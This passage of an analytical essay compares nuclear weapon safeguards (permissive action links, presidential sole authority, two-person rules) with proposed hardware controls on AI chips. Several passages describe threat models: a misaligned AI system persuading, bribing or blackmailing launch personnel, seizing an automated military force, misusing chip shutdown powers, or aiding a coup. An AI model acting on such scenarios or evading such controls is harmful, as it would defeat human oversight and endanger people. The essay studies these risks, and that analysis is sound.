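The Russian command system also made the weapons less attractive to own. Volodymyr Vasylenko, the diplomat who drafted Ukraine's original non-nuclear pledge, argued that a force tied to Russian control systems was incompatible with full independence. Ukraine's chief of staff recalled that as late as 1994 a Russian deputy defence minister offered to leave the missiles in place under Russian control and give Ukraine the ability to block a launch. This was close to what Kravchuk had wanted two years earlier. The foreign ministry had already warned that operating the missiles jointly would require a close alliance with Moscow,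 and it stopped the idea.

### American offers to share the technology

The United States has sometimes tried to help other nuclear powers lock their weapons. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so a lock on a Soviet missile would have protected Americans too. Harold Agnew, who had proposed the first PALs, later applied this argument to India, Pakistan, China and even Iran. Whoever has the weapons, he said, "you want to make sure there is no unauthorized use".

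American officials first approached the Soviet Union about PALs in 1971. Thomas Reed says the Soviets were not interested and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". He may be right about 1971, but others say the Soviets later developed a similar system. The devices made in Kharkiv and the PALs on the cruise missiles show that the Soviet Union had technical locks by the time it collapsed.

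In the early 1970s, American scientists helped France with PALs through "negative guidance". French scientists described their work, and the Americans told them when their approach was wrong. Because the Americans handed over no designs, they could get around the legal limits on sharing weapons technology.

American secrecy law was probably a greater obstacle in this episode than the NPT, although accounts usually name the treaty. Its ban on helping others to make or acquire nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and France is one of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes. The NPT was a more direct problem with Pakistan, which has never joined and does not count as a nuclear-weapon state under it. The American government decided that it could not legally supply PALs to Pakistan, although one could argue that a lock restrains the use of a weapon and does not help anyone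 to acquire it.

China asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about the design of American weapons.

In November 2007, the *New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly spent about $100 million since 2001 on protecting Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training, but not for PALs. Some American experts favoured sharing PALs because they considered Pakistan's weapons the most exposed to terrorists. The legal problem was one obstacle, and Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock would contain a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. Pakistan reportedly developed its own version instead.

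Helping a rival with locks could also expose more of its weapons to theft, even though each weapon would be safer. Locks allowed the United States to spread its weapons more widely in Europe, and another government might likewise use them to disperse weapons it had kept apart or unassembled.

### What each side would have needed to see

Pakistan's fear was reasonable, because later American PALs accept a code that disables the weapon. A supplier would only have had to keep one such code secret from the buyer.

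The protections against theft would also have kept the buyer from ruling this out. A modern PAL has far too many possible codes to try them all, and it limits wrong tries. The buyer also could not have opened the device to check if it was built to destroy itself when someone interfered with it.

To trust the lock, Pakistan would have needed the complete design, including any software, and permission to take finished devices apart. Suppose that the supplier delivered 100 locks, that 10 of them had a hidden code, and that the buyer chose 20 at random to dismantle. The chance of missing all 10 would be about 9.5%:

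(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

That would be a useful check only if the inspectors could recognize a hidden function. It would also have taught them how an American lock works, and they, or anyone they told, could then have looked for a way to bypass the locks on American weapons. Because a modern PAL is deep inside the weapon, its drawings might also have revealed something about the warhead around it, which was the worry with China.

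The United States would also have needed evidence that Pakistan had installed the locks and was using them. As the Minuteman story shows, even an installed lock may not protect much if its users leave it open. American engineers would have had to learn enough about Pakistan's warheads to fit the locks, and inspectors would have had to visit the weapons to check that the locks were in use. Pakistan could reasonably have feared that the same information would help the United States find and seize its weapons in a crisis.

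Negative guidance avoided part of this problem. France built its own locks, so there was no American component in which to hide anything. But the French had to reveal their work to the Americans and trust that the advice was honest.

Ukraine and Russia settled some questions of trust because both sides could check the answers. Watching someone dismantle a warhead, for example, is much easier than establishing that a sealed lock has no secret code. Kravchuk suspended transfers of tactical warheads because he had no proof that Russia was destroying them, and let the transfers resume once Ukrainian representatives could take part in verification. Blair (1993) proposed going further by storing warheads in Ukraine under American inspectors, so that Ukraine could be sure of being paid for the uranium. The two governments eventually agreed on compensation partly because Ukrainian scientists with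 old Soviet clearances already knew how much nuclear material each type of warhead contained.

Two states could also each install a lock, so that a weapon works only when both are open. Each could then prevent a launch without trusting the other's lock, as long as nobody could bypass its own. But each would need the other's cooperation to fire, so each would openly be giving a foreign government a kill switch. Kravchuk could have accepted that because he mainly wanted to stop launches from Ukrainian territory, but Pakistan could not, because it relies on its weapons to deter India.

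## Do these devices check who gives an order or what is ordered?

A weapon with two governments' locks would still fire on a mistaken order if both entered their codes. The locks cannot check whether an attack is lawful, whether the person ordering it is sane, or whether the warning that led to the order was true.

The official American standard is also mainly about who gives the order. The 1996 Department of Defense manual calls for measures to prevent anyone from deliberately launching or releasing a nuclear weapon "except when directed by competent authority". A President's order can meet that standard even if the reasons behind it are mistaken, but a colonel can't meet it by giving a sensible order.

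### Enabling and authorizing

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver repeatedly distinguishes the enabling message, which contains the code that unlocks a weapon, from the authorization message, which orders its use. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, similarly distinguish legal authority from physical ability. In most nuclear-armed countries, the people with the authority rank much higher than those with the ability. For example, an American President may order a Minuteman launch but can't turn the keys, and before 1977 a Minuteman crew could launch its missiles but had no right to do so without an order.

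The two-person rule divides the ability to launch but puts no limit on what the proper authority may order.

Lewis and Tertrais write that authentication codes "prove" that the sender is legally entitled to give the order. Strictly, a matching code shows only that the sender has the secret. Before a crew could conclude that a launch was justified, four more things would have to be true:

1. The sender obtained the secret properly.
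2. The sender was passing on the President's decision.
3. The decision was lawful, and the President was of sound mind.
4. The information behind the decision was correct.

The President's personal codes help with the second condition, but no code helps with the last two. An order based on the false alarm of 1979 could have met every condition except the fourth.

An enabling code may also unlock more than the President meant to use. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards focus on preventing unauthorized use before the President has authorized any use, and the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike. The danger presumably grows because some crews would by then have unlocked weapons and more freedom to act.

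### The President's sole authority

The President's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a form of use control. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Harry Truman established it to restrain his generals. The National Security Council wrote it into policy in 1948, leaving the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required".

Knight-Boyle describes this power as largely a policy tradition, though its defenders often cite the President's role as commander-in-chief. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in that role. The difference matters for reform because Congress can change a tradition by law but cannot take away a power the Constitution gives the President.

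Military leaders can advise the President but not veto a launch. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the "chain of command". He said he would help authenticate the order and make sure the President was "fully informed". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and "not designed to debate the decision".

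Military law limits what can be ordered. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, writes that doctrine clearly tells officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. An attack must also satisfy the law of war, which requires it to be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and respect the principle of humanity.

But officers may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal or they know it to be unlawful, according to an article in The Cipher Brief. Military lawyers strengthen this presumption by reviewing war plans in advance, though they can't judge the circumstances in which a President will use them. A strike that would be proportionate after a nuclear attack could be plainly unlawful if no attack had taken place.

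The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The consultations would involve senior officers who can talk to the President. A missile crew has only the short launch message, which gives it almost no basis for judging whether a strike is necessary or proportionate.

### Major Hering's question

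Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty in the 1970s, asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force removed him from training and discharged him in 1975. It argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful.

Crews could not answer Hering's question by following launch procedures, because the codes would match whatever the President's state of mind. The Air Force had a reason not to let crews investigate for themselves, since retaliation would then depend on the opinions of junior officers who knew very little about the crisis. But its position meant that those officers had no practical way to recognize most of the unlawful orders they had a duty to refuse.

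Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, raised a similar question with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asking whether people in the chain of command would recognize a valid, authenticated order as also being legal. He divided nuclear control into hardware such as PALs, "software" (rules and procedures), and "wetware" (people). He considered people the most important. Engineers could have built a launch system without people decades ago, but every generation of leaders has thought that foolhardy.

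People can disobey a proper order or panic, but they can also notice that an authentic order makes no sense. Lewis and Tertrais mention an American submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if he received a launch order in peacetime. Confirmation would tell him more about who sent the order, and a justification would let him judge the order itself. In a crisis, a launch order would seem less strange, and Lewis and Tertrais think crews might then carry out even a completely irrational one.

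### Requiring a second official

Dumbacher writes that reformers now focus on preventing an unwise first strike rather than an unauthorized launch. In a poll she cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the President's sole authority. The debate returned during the war in Iran, when Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the President's psychology increased the risk of nuclear use.

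The proposals differ in how much power they give people other than the President. *Unchecked and Unbalanced* (2019) recommends that the President need the agreement of both the secretary of defense and the attorney general to use nuclear weapons first. It opposes a stronger role for Congress on constitutional and strategic grounds. Lewis and Tertrais would require the President only to hear from the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, if time allowed. A House bill, H.R. 8902, would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress has not declared war. Dumbacher thinks that bills to limit first strikes are unlikely to pass.

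The most obvious objection is that getting approval takes time. If the President needed approval from two officials, and each could be reached in time 95% of the time, about one genuine order in ten would fail (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%), even if neither official ever refused. Reformers therefore usually exempt retaliation, and the Congressional Research Service reports general agreement that a President under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress or seek approval.

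That exemption leaves a gap when a warning is false. If a President launched in a case like that of 1979, the United States would be striking first, but everyone involved would believe that it was retaliating, so the second official's agreement would not be required. Giving the President more time would help more, and Feaver favours reforms that do this. One idea is for the President to order retaliation during an attack but delay carrying it out until a set hour. Dumbacher doubts that the military would adopt this, because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies.

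Critics also fear that an enemy would doubt American resolve if one official could block a launch. Lewis and Tertrais, who studied all nine nuclear-armed states, found no evidence that adversaries consider countries that make launch decisions collectively less credible. Their finding is useful but limited, because few countries decide this way and none of them protects as many allies as the United States does. Little evidence supports the critics' fear either, and their argument is weakest for a first strike, when nobody has yet attacked.

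An attorney general could judge whether an order was lawful, which a second launch officer can hardly do. But the attorney general and the secretary of defense both owe their jobs to the President and would probably see the same intelligence.

Crews would also need a way to tell that the officials had agreed. If Congress changed the law but not the codes, an order would look the same with or without the second official's agreement. The Pentagon could solve this by requiring a code from each official before it sent the order. But Feaver warns that people may find ways around radical hardware changes. He describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors don't know about or fully understand. Strategic Air Command's eight zeros are a good example.

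### What each safeguard verifies

A safeguard can check identity, agreement, physical circumstances or the content of an order.

| Safeguard | What it verifies | Kind of check | What it could still let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's card | The caller has the President's codes | Identity | A reckless order from the President |
| Sealed authenticator | The message came from a centre with the matching code | Identity | A false order from that centre |
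| PAL or other enabling code | Someone has supplied the right secret | Identity, in a weak form | A thief who has the code |
| Two-person rule and second launch centre | Several people acted together | Agreement | A mistake that they all share |
| Split knowledge | Enough holders contributed their shares | Agreement | A conspiracy among them |
| Unique signal from the crew | Someone acted deliberately | None of the four, since it only rules out accidents | Deliberate misuse |
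| Environmental sensing device | The weapon has gone through the motions of delivery | Physical circumstances | A launch against the wrong country |
| Active protection system | No sensor has detected interference | Physical circumstances | Any order that a crew carries out in the normal way |
| Lawyers' review of war plans | The plan is lawful under the expected conditions | Content, in advance | A lawful plan used after a false warning |
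| Duty to refuse unlawful orders | The order is not manifestly unlawful | Content | An order whose illegality the officer can't see |

In this table, only people check what is ordered. Environmental sensors come closest among the devices, but they respond to a flight profile that engineers set in advance, and a missile headed for the wrong target could match that profile.

Engineers can precisely specify how a missile moves in flight, but not the facts that would justify launching it. A device that checked whether the country was under attack would have to rely on radar, satellites and intelligence reports, the same sources that can mislead a President. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could give leaders false confidence in such information, sometimes without their knowing that AI had shaped it.

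### Three safeguards for automated forces

The lack of a content check becomes more serious if machines replace the people who could refuse. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, divides nuclear safeguards into three types that armed forces could also apply to military AI:

- **Integrity of command** means that forces act only on genuine orders. It depends on authentication codes and on communications that resist tampering.
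- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one compromised person or machine can control. It also means avoiding a weakness that all units share.
- **Soundness of command** is a check on orders from the top. Either more than one party must agree to use the force, or subordinates can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

A rule that two people must agree serves different purposes at different points in the chain of command. Requiring two officers in a missile control centre to act together limits the damage that one rogue officer can do. If the President needed a second official's consent, that official would be checking whether the order itself was sound.

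Torges argues that commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control against hackers and faulty machines. Commanders often resist soundness because it limits their own power, and introducing it usually requires their agreement.

The nuclear record mostly supports this. Kennedy ordered locks that strengthened his control over troops and allies, and many officers objected to locks that restricted them. U.S. presidents have kept their sole authority to order nuclear use. But resistance is not universal. Lewis and Tertrais report that parliamentary systems such as Britain's and India's tend to emphasize collective decisions on nuclear use, even where the prime minister can legally decide alone.

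In a human army, a corrupt order has to pass through many people who can question, delay or refuse it. Torges points to "loyal wingman" programmes, in which one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones. The drones replace human pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone could then take over coordinating the others, and further automation could eventually leave a single person in command of a fully automated force. A hacker, a coup leader or a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, would then need to control only the top of the chain of command.

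Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) similarly argues that leaders could replace military personnel with AI systems loyal only to them and stage a coup without human supporters. Both works describe what more advanced systems would make possible. The wingman programmes automate the lowest level of command, which is still far from a force with only one human in it.

### One command to a drone

To replace a soldier's refusal, engineers would have to build a machine that tests what it is ordered to do, such as a drone that receives the command "fly to this point and release".

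With a code check, a drone verifies the digital signature on a command. A valid signature shows that someone with the commander's secret key approved exactly this message. A serial number can stop a command from working twice. If the signature and serial number are both correct, the drone accepts any destination and any cargo.

The drone could instead check the command against a formal rule, one precise enough for a computer to apply, such as "release only if the point is inside the approved area and nobody is within 50 metres of it". The "provable contracts" that the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose would rely on this kind of check.

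| Situation | Code check alone | Rule check alone |
|---|---|---|
| The commander sends medical supplies to an empty field in the approved area | Accepts | Accepts |
| An impostor without the key sends the same command | Refuses | Accepts |
| The commander orders a bomb dropped on a visible crowd | Accepts | Refuses |
| The commander orders the same attack, but trees hide the crowd from the sensors | Accepts | Accepts |
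| The commander orders a life raft dropped to people in the water | Accepts | Refuses |

The drone needs to check both who gives an order and what is ordered, because the rule doesn't stop the impostor. Even with both checks, it gets the last two cases wrong, because its sensors miss the hidden crowd and its rule gives the wrong answer for the life raft.

An exception for rescue equipment would solve the life raft problem, but the drone would then have to know what it was carrying. The safe distance also depends on the cargo, since 50 metres may be plenty for a box of bandages but far too little for a bomb. Each exception makes the rule longer and adds another chance for a mistake. Shanahan expects enforcing prohibitions on AI agents to be much harder than directing them toward particular tasks.

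Simple commands also don't include their purpose. Torges describes how an order such as "Take and hold this island" becomes many small ones, such as steering a ship to certain coordinates. A computer can easily compare coordinates with a map, but they give little information about whether the operation is lawful. The original order gives more, but is much harder to turn into a formal rule. A series of commands could also be harmful even if each one passed the check on its own.

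Then there is the quality of the sensors. Suppose that a drone fleet receives 10,000 commands and that people are too close in 10 of those cases. The sensors notice them 98% of the time, but also report a person in 5% of the cases where nobody is there:

Correct refusals: 10 × 0.98 ≈ 10

Mistaken refusals: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

About 98% of refusals would be mistakes. Even if engineers cut the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000, about half of refusals would still be mistakes. Operators facing so many needless refusals would want a way to override the rule, which is how Feaver's paradox of control begins. A code check has much less of this problem because it almost always accepts a genuine signature, and an impostor has almost no chance of forging one.

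Someone also has to draw the map of approved areas and update it as conditions change. Anyone who can alter the map can make the drone accept a new target without changing the rule. The drone can require a signature on each new map, but a signature that correctly identifies who approved the map doesn't establish that the areas on it are safe.

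## Which AI proposals build on the nuclear example?

The comparison between nuclear locks and enforcement hardware for AI goes back mainly to two papers. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites the all-zero launch code as an example of how badly people have protected critical infrastructure. It says the code was in use for 15 years, which is probably an overestimate, and proposes hardware that acts only when it receives a mathematical proof of safety. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares a scheme for approving risky AI training runs to permissive action links.

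The first paper used the all-zeros code as a warning, and the second used PALs as a precedent for a control that might otherwise seem drastic. Neither borrowed a nuclear design. The more detailed hardware proposals of 2025 draw mostly on computer security.

### Provable contracts

A provable contract, in Tegmark and Omohundro's definition, uses secure hardware to check that an action complies with a formal specification before the action takes place. It could control a drone, a robot or a DNA synthesis machine, and would work roughly like this:

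1. A person or an AI system requests an action and supplies a proof that the action meets the specification.
2. A small program in the secure hardware, the proof checker, goes through the proof step by step. The hardware may also check digital signatures to establish who is asking.
3. If every step is valid, the hardware releases the motor, valve or other part that carries out the action. Otherwise the part stays locked.

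Suppose a warehouse cart must stay within 10 metres of its starting point. An AI system submits a program with five moves of at most 1.8 metres each. The proof shows that the cart can be at most 1.8 metres away after the first move, 3.6 after the second and 9 after the fifth, which is less than 10. The checker confirms the limit on each move and the arithmetic. The check doesn't depend on why the AI system is moving the cart or whether the system is honest.

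This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for general mathematics that is only 300 lines long. People can examine a program that short carefully, so Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker.

Finding a proof means searching through a huge number of candidates, which is easier if parts of the proof can be found separately. If a proof has 40 places with two possible symbols in each, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. If each half can be found separately, there are only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, or about 2.1 million. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and finding the proofs. AI has since become much better at both, so the harder problems now are probably writing the specification and describing the hardware accurately.

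Tegmark and Omohundro also apply provable contracts to nuclear weapons. Military personnel carry out launch rules written in classified manuals. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an advanced AI system could persuade, bribe or blackmail those people, so they would have secure hardware enforce precise conditions for each action instead. They treat nuclear weapons as something to protect with provable contracts, not as a model for how to build such contracts. The closest nuclear counterpart to a provable contract is the environmental sensing device, which also requires conditions that engineers specified in advance, but they do not make that comparison.

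### Can a proof cover a physical machine?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof may be the only way to guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. Their argument has three steps:

1. A computer has a finite number of states, and by a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof.
2. If a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must therefore be some way to violate it.
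3. A sufficiently powerful hostile AI may find that way and use it.

One objection, which also applies to proofs about locks, is that the machine may not match its description. The proof about the warehouse cart assumes each move covers at most 1.8 metres. If worn wheels make every move 15% too long, the cart ends up 10.35 metres away, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Omohundro and Tegmark reply that engineers can approximate any physical system as a computation and put limits on the error. If engineers could guarantee that the cart never overshoots by more than 10%, the proof could allow 1.98 metres per move, and the total of 9.9 metres would still be safe. But they list a practical framework for doing this with hardware among the unsolved problems.

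Their reply is convincing for wear and tear, which engineers can measure, but weaker for deliberate tampering, because an attacker can create conditions that nobody included in the model. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Intel's Software Guard Extensions, a protected area inside a processor, as an example of the secure hardware that companies already make. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the technology's history "cautionary" because researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in it. Tegmark and Omohundro could answer that Intel's product lacked the kind of proof they want, but some of the weaknesses involved the processor's physical behaviour, which a proof about its logic alone would have missed.

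A proof may also exist but be too long to use. One could in principle prove that a computer with only 100 bits of memory is safe by checking each of its 2¹⁰⁰ states, but at a billion states per second this would take about 40 trillion years. Useful proofs need shortcuts, which people have found for some complex programs. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved important properties of it, which the paper says took "gargantuan effort".

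Writing the specification is a separate problem. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write it with help from AI, and suggest starting with requirements much simpler than "don't drive humanity extinct". One example is that nobody should get into a computer without valid credentials. The Minuteman launch panel would have met that requirement because every crew had the valid setting.

The proposal demands more if the AI's own code needs a proof than if only its actions do. If the hardware checks each action, the AI system requesting it can be an ordinary neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI chips to run only code that carries a proof of its own safety, and they expect that such code generally won't be a neural network. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so developers would have to convert what these systems have learned into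 a different kind of program before the chips would run it.

Omohundro and Tegmark argue that a clever adversary can fake evidence but not a valid proof, and that advocates of other approaches should give "a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success". That is a fair demand of anyone who promises a guarantee, but it does not show that proofs can provide one for physical machines, and possibly no method can. Proofs look most promising for small parts with a simple job, such as a counter that limits how much a chip may compute, and least promising for a whole machine that an enemy has taken apart.

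### Approval by several parties

Sastry and colleagues propose dividing control over the "start switch" for large training runs. The parties could include regulators, independent auditors and an international body. An approval might work as follows:

1. The developer describes the planned run to the parties, including how much computing power it will use.
2. Each party assesses the risk and, if it approves, signs the workload with its own secret key.
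3. The AI chips check the signatures and start only if every required party has signed that exact workload.

They then cite PALs as a precedent and describe them as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon. One person with the code can open a PAL, so this description is not quite right. Ansari compares the scheme to split knowledge and the two-person rule, which are closer counterparts.

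Two missile officers check that a launch order is genuine, whereas the parties to a training run would judge whether the run was safe. The parties' role would be closer to that of the second official whom some reformers want to involve in a nuclear first strike. The chips would check only the parties' signatures, so they would allow an unsafe run if the parties mistakenly approved it.

The parties need details about a run to judge it, but the developer may want to keep those details secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These proofs use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a run stays below a limit without giving its exact size.

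They also see a political risk. If every party must agree, any one of them can block a useful technology, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. They call the whole scheme "speculative" and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

A later paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), develops the idea further, suggesting that chips could require approval from several states before a large new training run. Ansari reports that some versions need only a majority of a chosen group of governments, so no single government would have a veto. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no prototype, and nobody had settled who should sign, how to manage the keys or what should happen if one party didn't answer.

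### Licenses that expire

An operating license would let a chip work only for a limited time or a limited amount of computation. In Sastry and colleagues' version, a small extra processor on the chip would hold a signed digital certificate. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chipmaker could run the system. Without a valid certificate, the chip would slow down or stop.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this offline licensing and regard it as an option for a future in which the risks justify it. Ansari describes a more detailed design by James Petrie, one of the main researchers in the field. In outline:

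1. The chip generates a random number, which goes into the request for a new license.
2. The licensing authority signs a license that matches that number.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each computation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the chip stops working properly.

The random number keeps an owner from reusing an old license. Petrie would repeat the mechanism in thousands of small blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari thinks blocks that small leave too little room for protection against attack, but blocks twice the size would still use only 1% of the transistors.

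A different scheme, from the research organization RAND, would limit unlicensed chips to 1% of their normal performance. A three-month training run would then take 25 years, though the chips could still do small jobs.

The closest nuclear counterpart to the chip's license is the enabling code, which also has to come from outside. Sastry and colleagues do not draw this parallel. Unlike a PAL, which stays open until someone locks it again, a licensed chip locks itself when the license runs out.

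The length of the license creates a version of the always/never problem. Suppose licenses last 90 days, chips renew only on the last day, and renewal dates are spread evenly. If a regulator decides to shut down a fleet of chips, only a third will have stopped after 30 days. If the licensing service fails for 30 days, a third of properly used chips will stop too. With seven-day licenses, the regulator could stop every chip in the fleet within a week, but a week-long service failure would also stop every properly used chip.

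Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could disable computing infrastructure by misusing the power to switch off chips. Ansari sees the main objection to remote shutdown as political, because many states will not accept that a foreign government can turn off their chips.

### An enclosure around the chip

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is the most complete of these designs. Petrie and colleagues described it in 2025 reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and based it on a concept by their co-author David Dalrymple. Its two main parts are a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and its memory, and a guarantee processor inside the enclosure that sits between the chip and the outside world.

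To enforce a limit on the size of a training run, the system would work like this:

1. All data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which keeps track of how much computation the chip does.
2. Guarantee processors on different chips exchange signed messages, so that they can add up a run that uses thousands of chips.
3. The system produces a signed statement that the run stayed below the limit, without revealing its exact size.
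4. If the chip's settings include enforcement, the guarantee processor blocks work that would break the rule.
5. If sensors detect interference with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys. It can also burn out microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again.

The circuit that responds to tampering is separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Enforcement is optional, and an owner could use the system just to prove claims to others. The owner alone or a group of states could set the rules. To keep the rules and security current, the guarantee processor could require a software update about every three months and block the chip if it didn't get one.

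Petrie and colleagues compare AI with nuclear technology as a problem for international security, but their overview of the design does not mention weapon locks. The design's nuclear counterparts are a PAL buried deep in the weapon and the active protection system around it. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can check it for hidden functions.

*Part II* of the series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. Building the system into new AI chips would take too long to meet that goal. The paper estimates one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the change would be complete between about August 2030 and late 2034.

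Petrie and Aarne consider three faster options. Engineers could add a guarantee processor to existing equipment, for instance by replacing the part that connects a chip to the network. Manufacturers could change the firmware, the basic software built into the hardware, so that a chip needs occasional authorization. Or outside developers could write ordinary software for the processors that manage the AI chips. Firmware and software are the quickest to change but rely on the hardware's existing protection, and ordinary software is easier for an attacker to replace. Petrie and Aarne also want the added cost to be small, roughly 1–2% in typical cases, because developers would otherwise resist the system.

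### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof?

A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it, while a tamper-proof one is supposed to keep its protection during an attack. Petrie and Aarne argue that the right choice depends on what a state is promising. If it only has to show what it has done with its chips, evidence of tampering is enough. If it is promising what it will do in future, it could later break the seals openly, so the chip should disable itself before anyone gets past the controls.

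Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware should be the general standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material. A state with specialized laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so on thousands of chips without leaving traces would be very hard.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that a country has 100,000 chips and has tampered with 1,000 of them. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and can always recognize tampering, the chance that they miss every altered chip is about 5%:

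0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the country altered only 10 chips, the inspectors would catch it about 3% of the time. But 10 chips are far too few to train a leading AI model. Random inspections can therefore enforce a rule about large training runs quite well, even though they would rarely catch someone who needs only a few chips.

Nuclear weapons need stronger protection because even one is dangerous. The numbered seals on missile launch panels only show tampering, but weapons with active protection systems also damage themselves when someone tampers with them. Tegmark and Omohundro set a much higher standard than either: hardware that is provably secure against a superintelligent adversary. O'Gara and colleagues call for robust anti-tamper techniques that might have to withstand attacks by states, and list this as an open challenge.

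### What exists in 2026

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware in April 2026. Most of those that regulators could already use involve monitoring, inspection or legal controls. The four proposals described above were still some way from use:

| Proposal | Closest nuclear counterpart | Do its authors draw the parallel? | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable contract | Environmental sensing device | No, though they want to protect nuclear weapons with it | On paper, with no established framework for physical hardware when they proposed it |
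| Approval by several parties | Two-person rule and split knowledge | Yes, but Sastry and colleagues compare it to PALs | No prototype, and rated "speculative" by Ansari |
| Expiring license | Enabling code | No | Detailed circuit designs, but still needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Buried PAL with active protection | Only a general comparison of AI with nuclear technology | Some components exist, but the full system needs research and development |

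Some of the required technology is already on the market. Nvidia's H100 can check that its firmware is genuine and report its configuration in a form that is hard to fake. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying. These products show that a chip can check a signature before it carries out an operation. But Nvidia designed its protections mainly to protect customers who share a cloud data centre, not to resist physical attacks by the chip's owner.

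Researchers have also tried out parts of the proposed systems. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on software that creates a trustworthy record of how a developer trained a model.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) tested a way to slow an AI chip instead of shutting it down completely. They reduced the chip's access to its fast internal memory, which cut its performance by up to 80% on some tasks. The change took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a thousandth of a second, and needed very little extra circuitry. No nuclear lock has a setting between open and shut. But the test was a simulation of an older Nvidia chip, and the design assumes that attackers cannot alter the chip. Ma and Forzani also note that most other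 enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals that nobody could build as they stand.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are closer to requiring chips that help reveal their location than chips that enforce safety rules. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

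The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the government a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's requirement that the mechanism allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be hardware or software, but regular inspections of the buyer's site would also count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a buyer could prepare for inspections on a predictable schedule, and notes that nuclear inspectors avoid predictable schedules.

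The strictest option would have a chip respond to pings from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the ping, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, as long as the chip's secret key stays in the chip. Ansari rates the software version as a near-term possibility.

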